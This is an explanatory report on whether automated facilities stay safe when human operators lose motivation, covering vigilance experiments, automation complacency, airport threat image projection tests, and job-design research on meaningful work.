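# Can a machine-run facility be trusted when its operators have lost their sense of purpose? Human oversight and institutional legitimacy

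## What operators do in a machine-run facility, and how their oversight can fail

In a machine-run facility, automatic equipment does the routine work of control while people watch. Nuclear power stations and chemical plants have run this way for decades, and driverless test cars and AI software agents are more recent examples. An *operator* is a person responsible for watching such a system and intervening when it goes wrong. *Oversight* is watching a system with the knowledge, authority and means to correct or stop it. Oversight clearly needs equipment and training, but it is less clear whether it also needs a *sense of purpose*, an operator's belief that the work matters and that doing it well makes a difference. The answer depends partly on how operators spend their time.

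### An ordinary shift

*Site Visit #1*, by researchers for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a highly automated control room at a plant outside the United States. The plant had run for about ten years and had more automation than American stations of the time, with two digital computers running many of the automatic systems. The technology was old enough that operators selected items on screen with light pens. They could choose among more than 1,100 displays, but experienced operators called up a favourite set at the start of the shift and usually left it there until they needed something else. Based on interviews at the plant, the estimate was 20 to 25 display changes in eleven hours of normal running, or roughly one every half hour, and 50 to 60 on a busy shift. Changing a display doesn't send a command to the plant, so these numbers are a loose guide to how often operators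 act.

*Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators* (Jensen, 2015) reports on nine eight-hour shifts that Jensen observed in the control room of a nuclear plant. The minimum crew was a shift supervisor, a foreman, a technical advisor and three licensed reactor operators. Every twenty minutes, Jensen gave each participating reactor operator a form to rate how busy the last twenty minutes had been and how alert they now felt compared with the start of the shift. Of 560 alertness ratings, 19 were in the range where, from what Jensen saw, people were struggling to stay awake. All 19 came from about three in the morning onwards, and 17 of them followed a period with little to do. In the first half of the day shift, busier operators were slightly less alert, so having little to do was mainly a problem at night. These are self-ratings from one plant, and being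 given a form every twenty minutes may itself have helped keep operators awake.

Operators outside the control room stay busy even when the plant is highly automated. Bruce Power's *Nuclear Operator Realistic Job Preview* (2026), a booklet for job applicants from a Canadian company with eight reactors, describes the operators who walk the plant rather than the licence holders at the main panels. It says that automation limits their hands-on work, that many tasks are repetitive, and that they have little discretion in how to do them. Still, they fill every shift with checking pumps and gauges, testing equipment, taking samples, cleaning, and paperwork. The booklet also promises meaningful work, but because it is a recruiting document, its admissions about repetition are probably more reliable than its promises.

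Control room operators are more active than the count of display changes suggests. In a talk on nuclear control rooms, Emilie Roth of the Westinghouse Science and Technology Center questioned the common assumption that normal running is a quiet period in which operators simply wait for a signal. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* reports field studies at two plants with different control rooms, where operators had developed strikingly similar strategies to make monitoring easier. In a follow-up at a more automated plant, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, researchers watched eleven operators for about 88 hours and concluded that they actively regulate their workload to keep it within their capacity. If so, good monitoring includes work that operators set themselves, and a sense of purpose could plausibly make a difference there.

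### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the standard account of how human oversight of automated systems defeats itself. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works. She argues that a designer who regards people as unreliable automates every task a machine can do. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and nobody has checked that these make a sensible job. Usually the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not.

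Operators need practice to take over from a machine well. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. But physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. This is *skill loss*, the decline in someone's ability to do or judge a task by hand after a machine has taken it over. If a person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, and the situation calls for more skill than normal operation does.

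Operators' knowledge also fades without use, because people most easily recall what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching does not replace. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who is suddenly called on to switch from monitoring to control must decide on minimal information. She also passed on a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

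The operators' remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch, and concluded that even a "highly motivated" person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not know about the failure. When the compensation ended, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

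If a computer takes more variables into account than a person can, and does so faster, even an alert operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

In a recent example, Yokogawa (2023), the control-system supplier, announced that a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, would formally adopt an AI program to run a distillation column after a field test of almost a year. The program had learned by trial and error on a simulator to work two valves that the plant's ordinary control system had never managed. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff report that it sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of, and that they can stop it and return to the normal control system if anything goes wrong. Before the AI, however, operators worked those two valves by hand, with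 frequent interventions and a heavy workload. The fallback therefore seems to depend on a skill they now have little chance to practise.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Kaber and Endsley proposed dividing the work differently, and tested ten divisions of labour between person and computer by having thirty students clear moving targets from a screen. The students cleared the most targets when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. Ten-minute trials with students are weak evidence of how operators perform in their tenth year in a control room, but the result does count against automating everything a machine can do.

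Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the same problems in three newer fields of technology. The automation company ABB concedes at least part of the argument in *The Control Room Levels Up*, acknowledging that operators who supervise more of a process have less chance to get to know it well, and that oil and gas firms must now build that knowledge deliberately.

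Other suppliers hope to build the knowledge into the machine instead. Honeywell (2026) launched a control-room system called Experion Cognition, which makes decisions as well as recommendations. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*, its AI agents help to resolve abnormal situations, so that less experienced operators can run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. This would move Bainbridge's line rather than remove it, because people would still handle the cases the agents cannot resolve, and some of those people would never have been veterans. The evidence so far comes from a trial in a live petrochemical plant. *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, describes the completed proof of concept and gives percentages for potential savings.

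### Attention, skill, willingness and authority

Oversight can fail for want of any one of four things, even when the other three are in good order.

The most familiar failure is one of *attention*. The reactor operators told Jensen at five in the morning that they were far less alert than at the start of the shift. They were licensed and had full authority to act, and nothing suggests that they did not care. They were short of sleep, stimulation, or both.

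An alert operator can still lack *skill*. They might notice the level in a column drifting, take manual control at once and set the level swinging, because they last did this by hand four years ago. Conversely, an operator can find every night shift tedious and still handle the one real upset well.

*Willingness* fails when an operator sees a problem, knows the remedy and is free to apply it, but doesn't. Suppose a pressure reading has risen slowly all evening. The operator has reported similar problems before and heard nothing back, so they leave this one for the morning crew.

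*Authority* is an operator's permission to act and confidence in having that permission. During the AI's first 35 days in charge of the column at Yokkaichi, operators phoned several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were watching, felt uneasy and could go back to the previous way of running the column, but they were apparently unsure whether the decision was theirs. A phone call matters little in a slow process, but in a fast one it could use up all the time available to act.

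Losing a sense of purpose most directly affects operators' willingness. It may also affect their attention and, if they stop practising, their skill over the years. It does not affect their formal authority.

### Purpose, trust in the machine and trust in the institution

An operator may stop checking the screens because the work no longer seems to matter, or because they trust the machine too much. *Automation complacency* means checking a machine less than its real chance of failure warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Checking a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one is sensible, as long as the checking still matches the risk. One of the Yokkaichi staff put the AI's reliability at 100 per cent, and an operator who believed that literally would have no reason to check it, even if they loved the job. The two conditions call for different remedies, because a complacent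 operator should start checking again after a visible failure, whereas one who has stopped caring might not.

*Automation bias* is a related error in which operators rely on a machine's advice, or on the lack of a warning, instead of checking the evidence themselves. Kaber and Endsley describe an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people aboard. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly, the system that should have warned them did not work, and they took off without a manual check.

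Purpose is also different from *internal legitimacy*, the operators' belief that their institution's rules and leaders deserve to be followed. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Monitoring is, in her words, "very boring but very responsible", and it takes away the skilled work that gave operators their status. These operators still cared enough about the work to ignore the rule about who should do it.

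*Public legitimacy* is the belief of outsiders that an institution has the right to run a hazardous facility. It can differ sharply from the crew's regard for its managers. People confuse the two because the operator's presence supports both. Bainbridge observed that some systems keep a human component because the public will not accept high risks without one. An operator may therefore be in the control room partly to reassure the public, and may still reassure them long after he or she has stopped paying attention.

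### Four questions about trust

The question of whether such a facility can be trusted once its operators have lost their sense of purpose is too large to answer all at once, so we split it into four smaller questions.

For Bainbridge, how much safety depends on the operator was a matter of time. If a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in some reactors, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do that too. Where the process allows several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, so someone or something must stabilise it. A listless crew is less of a danger when the outcome depends less on a person's quick response, although people still have to maintain the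 automatic protection.

Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that a sense of purpose does little to help operators watch a quiet screen. Purpose may matter more in the work described by the field studies, where operators organise their own monitoring and can presumably do so with more or less care. Experiments on meaning at work and on legitimacy are also relevant.

An institution can try to make up for the loss by installing better alarms, paying for simulator hours, or following Jensen's advice to keep the night crew busy. It can also use *planted tests*, harmless artificial faults or targets inserted into real work to keep operators alert and measure how many they catch. Bainbridge warned against a crude version of this, raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting the system. All these measures cost money during the long periods when nothing goes wrong,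 so they rely on *institutional constancy*, an organisation's ability to keep its safety commitments across changes of staff, leaders and generations.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether operators have lost their sense of purpose. Inspectors and neighbours mostly see records and routines, which can continue after operators have stopped paying attention. Plants have long made operators keep a log by hand to force them to look at the instruments. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An inspector who reads the log the next morning cannot tell from it whether the operator was paying attention.

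## Watchkeeping experiments and planted tests in airport screening

Experimenters can measure attention more directly than an inspector can from a logbook, because they decide when each signal appears and can count how many the observer reports. Psychologists have tested people on watch this way since the 1940s, and airports now test baggage screeners in much the same way during ordinary shifts.

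### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. They missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews, points out that these men had extensive training and obvious motivation. They missed submarines even though their purpose was clearer than that of most watchkeepers.

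The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a simplified version of it. Participants in his Clock Test watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report each time it jumped two steps at once. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the double jump came 12 times in 20 minutes, far more often than anything goes wrong in most control rooms. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

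Mackworth reported in 1948 that participants watching a featureless dial for two hours caught about 84 per cent of its double jumps in the first half-hour, then about 74, 73 and 72 per cent in the next three. Most of the fall, which Shalev calls drastic, came between the first and second half-hours. Participants still caught nearly three in four signals in the last half-hour, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention is a little too strict.

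Later experiments mostly agree on that shape. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, such as a light coming on, the loss in detection was small, quick and practically complete after 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner put down to tired eyes. He sharply criticised the studies because few researchers had properly measured detection before the watch began, and many reported averages over ten to thirty minutes, which hides the steepest part of the fall.

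Teichner also pointed out that most participants served for only one or two sessions, a limitation that matters more when the results are applied to people who watch for a living. He had been a participant several times himself, and from his own reactions he suspected that people try a little less each time they come back. Experiments this short are poor evidence of how people perform after years in a job.

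Several things brought detection back up. Participants who took a break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the first 75 years of this research. In another version of the test, participants waited for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth warned another group to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was supposedly in a danger zone, but the warning made no difference.

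The telephone call may have worked as encouragement or simply as an interruption. Klein and Feltmate treat it as an interruption, and add that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Either way, a change in the routine helped more than a briefing about which moments were important. Nothing depended on the clock, so the clock experiments don't show how much it matters whether workers find the task meaningful.

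### Too little stimulation, or too much effort

Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls. On one account, watching for rare signals gives people too little to do. They get bored, begin to respond mindlessly, and turn their attention to their own thoughts. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence for this. People have performed worse on an undemanding watch than on the same kind of watch with a second task added. They report more wandering thoughts as the session goes on, and they do better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging. Jensen's reactor operators, who became less alert on quiet nights, would fit this account.

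The opposing account is that watching is hard work. An observer has to keep comparing the screen with a faint or unusual signal, which uses up mental resources faster than they recover. In support of this, several experiments have found steeper declines on more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse.

Both accounts have respectable evidence behind them, so neither can be complete. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a compromise in which people perform best at a moderate load and worse when the load is lighter or heavier. In one recent experiment, performance declined on an easy task and on a hard one but held steady on a task of medium difficulty. Other experiments have not always replicated that result.

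Mackworth's telephone call is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the depletion account. If an hour of watching had used up a mental resource, a short message should not have restored it. The brain may instead keep an energy reserve and draw on it only when the task seems worth the effort, but researchers have yet to show that such a reserve causes the changes in performance.

Other theories attribute lapses to a trade-off rather than a shrinking supply. In these theories, people continuously weigh the benefit of staying on a task against other uses of their attention, mostly without being aware of it, and on a quiet watch the balance gradually shifts away from the task. A sense of purpose would probably matter here, since an operator who sees no point in the work has less reason to stay with it. But when experimenters added rewards to a watch, performance improved only briefly.

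The psychologist Peter Hancock has gone further, arguing that experimenters create the decline by making people watch something they did not choose. In one case that fits his argument, Hemmerich and colleagues report that people checking mammograms for signs of cancer, where the stakes are much higher than in a laboratory, did not become less able to pick them out over time. But they also cite declines in realistic automated-driving studies and in military and surveillance work, so high stakes do not always prevent the decline. People also do better when they control the pace of the task, but an operator waiting for a machine to fail cannot control it.

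### Failing to see and failing to report

An observer may miss a signal because they did not notice it, or because they half-noticed it and decided it was probably nothing. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. They need the hit rate *H*, which is the share of real signals the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of non-signals the observer reports by mistake. The function *z* converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Two measures follow:

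*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well the observer can tell a signal from a non-signal. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a signal, and a higher value means a more reluctant observer.

A hypothetical observer starts with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Two hours later, these have fallen to 72 per cent and 2 per cent. Sensitivity is 2.64 at both times, but the criterion has risen from about 0.33 to 0.74. The observer can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but has become more cautious. Anyone who looked only at the hit rate would conclude that the observer's perception had deteriorated. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticises current research for relying on detection rates in this way.

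The first researchers to apply the theory disagreed. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that observers had become more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they had become less sensitive. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that sensitivity fell only in special conditions, mainly when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But in 1995 See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies.

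Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may be an artefact. Observers on watch rarely raise false alarms, so their false-alarm rate has little room to fall. As they grow more cautious, only their hit rate drops, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity even if their true sensitivity hasn't changed. Complete lapses of attention can have the same effect. McCarley and Yamani used a method that accounts for such lapses separately, and found that sensitivity fell while caution and lapses increased. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger dataset and found an increase in lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity.

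Klein and Feltmate accept that many of the measured losses could be artefacts, but they think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity altogether. They also doubt that a single theory will explain all the findings. As of late 2025, caution and lapses of attention are the better-supported general explanations, and true loss of sensitivity remains in dispute. The difference matters to employers because an operator who notices a drifting reading and keeps quiet might speak up if managers treated false alarms differently. That change would not help an operator who was not paying attention.

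### When a reliable machine competes with other work

Mackworth's participants usually had nothing to do but watch, whereas most operators have other duties and watch a machine that generally handles faults by itself. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reproduced that situation in an experiment that produced the first firm evidence of automation complacency.

Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. An automatic routine handled a third task, monitoring the engine gauges and correcting malfunctions, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those.

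The experimenters varied the routine's reliability. For some participants it caught about 88 per cent of the malfunctions throughout, and for others about 56 per cent. For the rest it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. On average, the first group caught about a third of the failures and the second caught about four in five. But a separate group that had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

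The other tasks mattered because they competed for attention. The marker visibly wandered off if a participant neglected the joystick, but the routine usually dealt with any problem on neglected gauges, so the participant never found out. People with a steady routine seem to have cut back their checks too far, while a routine that kept changing gave people a reason to look again. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the later research and also concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. The supervisor of a driverless test car can face that competition too.

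This is compatible with Mackworth's finding that detection declined even though most participants had only the clock to watch, because the signals were different. A double jump is over in an instant, whereas an out-of-range gauge stays that way for a while, so someone who looks away briefly can still catch it. Klein and Feltmate cite Donald Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection does not decline when signals persist. This suggests that keeping an abnormal reading on display until somebody acknowledges it would be a cheap improvement for any control room.

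Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experienced people as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affected experts and teams, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. In one set of experiments, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a computer aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid changed where the controllers looked, and when it failed to flag a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without an aid.

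Warning people that a machine might fail appears to affect them less than seeing it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with the help of a computer that diagnosed faults. They told everyone the computer could be wrong, but only half saw it make mistakes during training. The experimenters then recorded which readings each person checked before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it.

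Participants who had seen the computer make mistakes during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not thoroughly enough. When the computer later gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they tended to be the ones who had been checking least. Failure training therefore improved checking but didn't eliminate the error that checking was supposed to prevent. With 24 participants, the experiment was too small to measure modest differences in how often people followed bad advice. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts once an operator returns to a machine that is nearly always right.

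### Fewer faults and more of them missed

A more reliable machine gives operators fewer faults to catch, but it may also make them worse at catching the ones that remain. Whether the plant becomes safer depends on which faults become rarer. In a hypothetical plant, an upgrade cuts routine faults from 10 to 1 per 1,000 hours but leaves severe faults at 0.5 because it does not address their causes. The operators' detection rate, assumed to be the same for both kinds of fault, falls from 80 to 30 per cent.

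| Per 1,000 hours (invented figures) | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Routine faults | 10 | 1 |
| Routine faults missed | 2 | 0.7 |
| Severe faults | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Severe faults missed | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The operators now miss half as many faults in total, 1.05 instead of 2.1, but they miss severe faults three and a half times as often. A manager who counted only the total would overlook this increase and call the upgrade a success. If a missed severe fault does more than 5.2 times the harm of a missed routine one, the upgrade has made the plant more dangerous. In a real plant, severe faults might be more conspicuous than routine ones, which would make the increase in missed severe faults smaller.

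Experiments on visual search give some reason to expect people to miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects on cluttered screens, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the screens contained one, and 30 per cent when one screen in a hundred did.

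Part of the explanation is that caution about reporting pays when targets are rare. Suppose a proportion *p* of bags contains a threat. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a screener should report a threat only when the evidence favours it by a ratio of at least

β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half the bags contain a threat, β is 1. If one bag in a hundred does, β is 99, and the screener should pass every bag unless the evidence of a threat is overwhelming. A miss would have to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm to bring β back to 1. Missing a bomb is surely worse than that, but daily experience makes misses seem less serious to screeners, because every false alarm lengthens the queue and annoys a passenger, while a missed threat usually goes unnoticed.

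People also give up searching sooner when they seldom find anything, and some errors are hasty. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed that, with harder images, people who could correct themselves still missed many rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues found the same tendency in 2013 among newly trained American airport screeners, so professional training doesn't remove it either.

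If people miss targets because they are rare, making them more frequent should help. In earlier experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) interrupted a search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and participants got feedback. Participants missed fewer targets when the search for rare ones resumed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a similar effect in watchkeeping, where people who trained with frequent signals did better later, whether signals were then frequent or rare.

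### Threat Image Projection

Airports can use *Threat Image Projection* (TIP), software in the X-ray machine, to keep screeners alert. At checkpoints, it occasionally merges a stored image of a gun, knife or explosive device into the X-ray image of a real bag. For hold luggage, which screeners often inspect from another room, it can also show a complete image of a bag that does not exist.

Screeners do not know which images contain a planted threat. They press a button when they see something suspicious. If it was a planted test, they see a message identifying it as one and then examine the real bag without it. If they miss the planted threat or take too long, they see a message that they missed it. If they press the button when the software has not added anything, the alarm might be real and staff have to deal with the bag. The system records the result and provides two things that helped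 in the experiments, more frequent targets and prompt feedback.

The main score is the percentage of planted threats that the screener catches. Airports can break it down by type of threat, for example to see whether people find guns easily but miss explosives. A screener who becomes suspicious of everything will catch more planted threats without being any better at recognising them. Correcting for that requires the false-alarm rate, which can't be measured cleanly on ordinary bags because some contain objects that a careful screener should query. The more complete measures that laboratory researchers prefer are therefore difficult to calculate at a checkpoint.

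Evaluations suggest that TIP can measure skill when airports use it carefully. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) found that computer training raised screeners' TIP scores at work, even for threats that had not appeared in the training, which is good evidence that the scores respond to real improvement. The study does not show that TIP itself keeps screeners alert, which would require a comparison with similar screeners working without it. With a planted threat in every hundredth bag, screeners could still miss many threats, since Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 per cent of targets when targets appeared on one screen in a hundred.

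TIP records also let researchers study watchkeeping on the job, where results vary more than in the laboratory. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed records from an international airport and found that detection fell with time at the screen when bags arrived quickly. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners review simulated baggage for an hour and found no decline. European rules are cautious and normally allow screeners no more than 20 minutes of continuous image review before a break of at least 10 minutes from the screen.

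Threat image projection (TIP) has limits that more data would not remove. Screeners can learn to recognise images they have seen before, and practising on familiar weapons does little to prepare them for a device nobody has thought of. TIP also tests only how well screeners read X-ray images, not whether a colleague searches the right part of the bag or whether anyone notices what a passenger is carrying on their body. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Such tests cover the whole checkpoint, but they are too expensive to run on every shift.

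Tests would be harder to plant in a control room than at an airport checkpoint. A false image of a gun delays a screener by a few seconds, but an operator who sees a false pressure reading may close a valve. The software would have to intercept the response before it reached the plant, and withdraw the test at once if a real fault occurred. Operators might also start to assume that any strange reading was a test, which is close to Bainbridge's worry about lost trust. Simulator exercises avoid these dangers, but the people in them know they are being examined, so their performance is a better guide to their skill than to their attention during a routine shift.

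### How many tests are enough

Even a well-designed programme can produce scores that mean very little if it runs too few tests, because luck then plays a large part. Suppose, in another invented example, that an operator catches 16 of 20 planted tests, a score of 80 per cent. The exact binomial 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent, so the operator might be missing anywhere from about one fault in twenty to almost half of them.

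A colleague who catches 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent, looks much worse. But their interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent and overlaps heavily with the first, so a manager who disciplined one and praised the other could easily be rewarding luck. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) reached a similar conclusion from real TIP data, and advised airports to combine results over a long enough period to get an adequate sample before judging an individual, and to allow for some images being much harder than others.

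With 160 catches in 200 tests, the interval would narrow to roughly 74 to 85 per cent. An airport can run that many tests because its screeners look at hundreds of bags in a shift. A control room that planted one test a week for each operator would need almost four years, and the operator's attention could have changed a great deal by then.

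## Experiments on whether purpose and legitimacy change how people work

A manager who sees an operator miss several planted tests in a row still doesn't know whether that operator was tired, was badly trained or no longer cared. Researchers who study motivation instead make a job seem more or less worthwhile, or ask employees whether they respect the people in charge, and then look at how those employees work. Most of them have studied jobs in which something happens every few minutes, such as fundraising, banking and labelling images, so we have to infer how their results apply to a control room.

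### The job characteristics model

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, set out the *job characteristics model*, one of the best-known theories of what makes a job motivating. In their view, people push themselves to do well when they find the work meaningful, feel responsible for how it turns out and learn how well they did. Doing well then feels good, so people try to do it again. The cycle stops when one of these conditions disappears. Hackman and Oldham doubted, for example, that someone with full responsibility for a meaningful task would stay motivated without ever learning the results, which is roughly the position of many operators of quiet, reliable plants.

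The model traces these conditions to five features of a job, which employees rate from 1 to 7:

- *Skill variety* is the range of activities and abilities that the job calls for.
- *Task identity* is how far the person completes a whole piece of work with a visible result.
- *Task significance* is how much the job affects other people. Hackman and Oldham contrast workers who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes with workers who fill boxes with paper clips, which may take no less skill.
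- *Autonomy* is the person's freedom to decide when and how to do the work.
- *Feedback* is how clearly people can see, from doing the work, whether they are doing it well.

Variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible, and feedback gives them knowledge of the results. Hackman and Oldham combined the ratings into one score, which runs from 1 to 343:

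motivating potential = [(variety + identity + significance) / 3] × autonomy × feedback

Because the formula averages the first three ratings, a high rating on one can make up for a low rating on another. Autonomy and feedback each multiply the rest of the formula, so a very low rating on either keeps the score low, however high the other ratings are.

Suppose an operator passively monitors an automated plant. The job has little variety (2) and no product of the operator's own (2), but a mistake could hurt thousands of people, so the job rates 7 for significance. The operator has little discretion (2) and almost no feedback (1), since a careful shift and a careless one usually end the same way. Multiplying the average of the first three ratings by the other two gives 11/3 × 2 × 1, or about 7. A second operator at a similar plant runs regular drills and has real authority to intervene. With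 ratings of 4, 4, 7, 5 and 5, that job scores 5 × 5 × 5, or 125.

Both operators already give significance the top rating. If the passive monitor had instead rated it 1, and a speech from the plant manager raised it to 7, the score would rise from about 3 to about 7. Giving an operator who already rated significance at 7 a weekly report on the faults they had caught and missed might raise feedback from 1 to 5 and the score from about 7 to 37. According to the formula, then, telling bored staff that their work is important achieves almost nothing while they have no discretion and no way of knowing how they are doing.

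That conclusion depends on multiplying the ratings, and later researchers found little reason to do so. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001) describes a 1987 analysis of nearly 200 studies, in which Fried and Ferris found that adding the five ratings predicted outcomes at work better than the formula did. Evans and Ondrack found little support for multiplication among 1,193 blue-collar workers in Ontario, and Hinton and Biderman found none across 195 positions. One study of 94 nursing employees favoured the original formula, but only for detecting differences in how people respond to their jobs.

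On a simple sum, which runs from 5 to 35, the passive monitor scores 14 and the operator with drills scores 25, a much smaller gap than 7 against 125. A speech that raised significance from 1 to 7 would now add six points and the weekly report would add four, so speeches no longer look useless. But under either formula, a speech can't raise the score of an operator who already rates the job's significance at 7, and people who run hazardous plants usually know that the plants are hazardous.

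The model is also much better at predicting how people feel about a job than how well they do it. Hackman and Oldham tested it on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The median correlation between finding the work meaningful and being motivated was 0.64. The correlation between finding it meaningful and managers' ratings of performance was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Part of the difference may arise because employees reported both meaningfulness and motivation on the same questionnaire, which tends to inflate the correlation between them. The later research that Boonzaier and colleagues reviewed also found strong links with satisfaction and motivation but weak ones with performance.

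### Callers, lifeguards and radiologists

Surveys like these cannot show that meaningful work causes better work, because good employees may simply end up in better jobs. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving some people a reason to value their job and comparing them with colleagues who were not given that reason.

Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2006) tested whether meeting someone who had benefited from their work changed how callers at a fundraising organisation performed. One group briefly met a beneficiary, a second read a letter from that person and discussed it among themselves, and a third had no contact. A month later, the callers who had met the beneficiary were spending 142 per cent more time on the phone and raising 171 per cent more money. The other two groups had not improved significantly.

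Most of that gain came from the callers spending more time on the phone. They spent 2.42 times as long on calls as before and raised 2.71 times as much money, which is only about 12 per cent more per minute, so they may also have done the work slightly better.

Adam Grant, the organisational psychologist behind that experiment, reported three more in *The significance of task significance* (2008). In one, fundraising callers who learned how much their work mattered improved on their own earlier results and did better than two comparison groups. In another, the effect depended on how conscientious people were and how much they cared about helping others, so members of a facility's crew may respond differently.

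The remaining experiment involved lifeguards, who, like operators, spend long periods watching for a rare emergency. They read stories about other lifeguards who had rescued drowning swimmers. Grant (2013) reports that their monthly hours rose by 43 per cent and that supervisors' ratings of their efforts to keep swimmers safe rose by 21 per cent. Written stories worked here even though a letter had done nothing for the callers. The stories were about people doing the same job, which may have made them easier to take personally.

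Neither result measures how well the lifeguards watched the water. Someone who volunteers for extra shifts is not necessarily quicker to notice a swimmer in trouble, and supervisors can see a lifeguard's helpfulness more easily than their attention. Longer hours could even make lifeguards worse at noticing trouble by tiring them.

Two experiments in health care come closer to measuring careful work. According to Grant, nurses who met a person who would use the surgical kits they were assembling worked 64 per cent longer than a control group, produced more than twice as much and made 15 per cent fewer errors. In the other experiment, by Turner and colleagues in 2008, radiologists' diagnostic accuracy rose by 46 per cent when scans came with a photograph of the patient.

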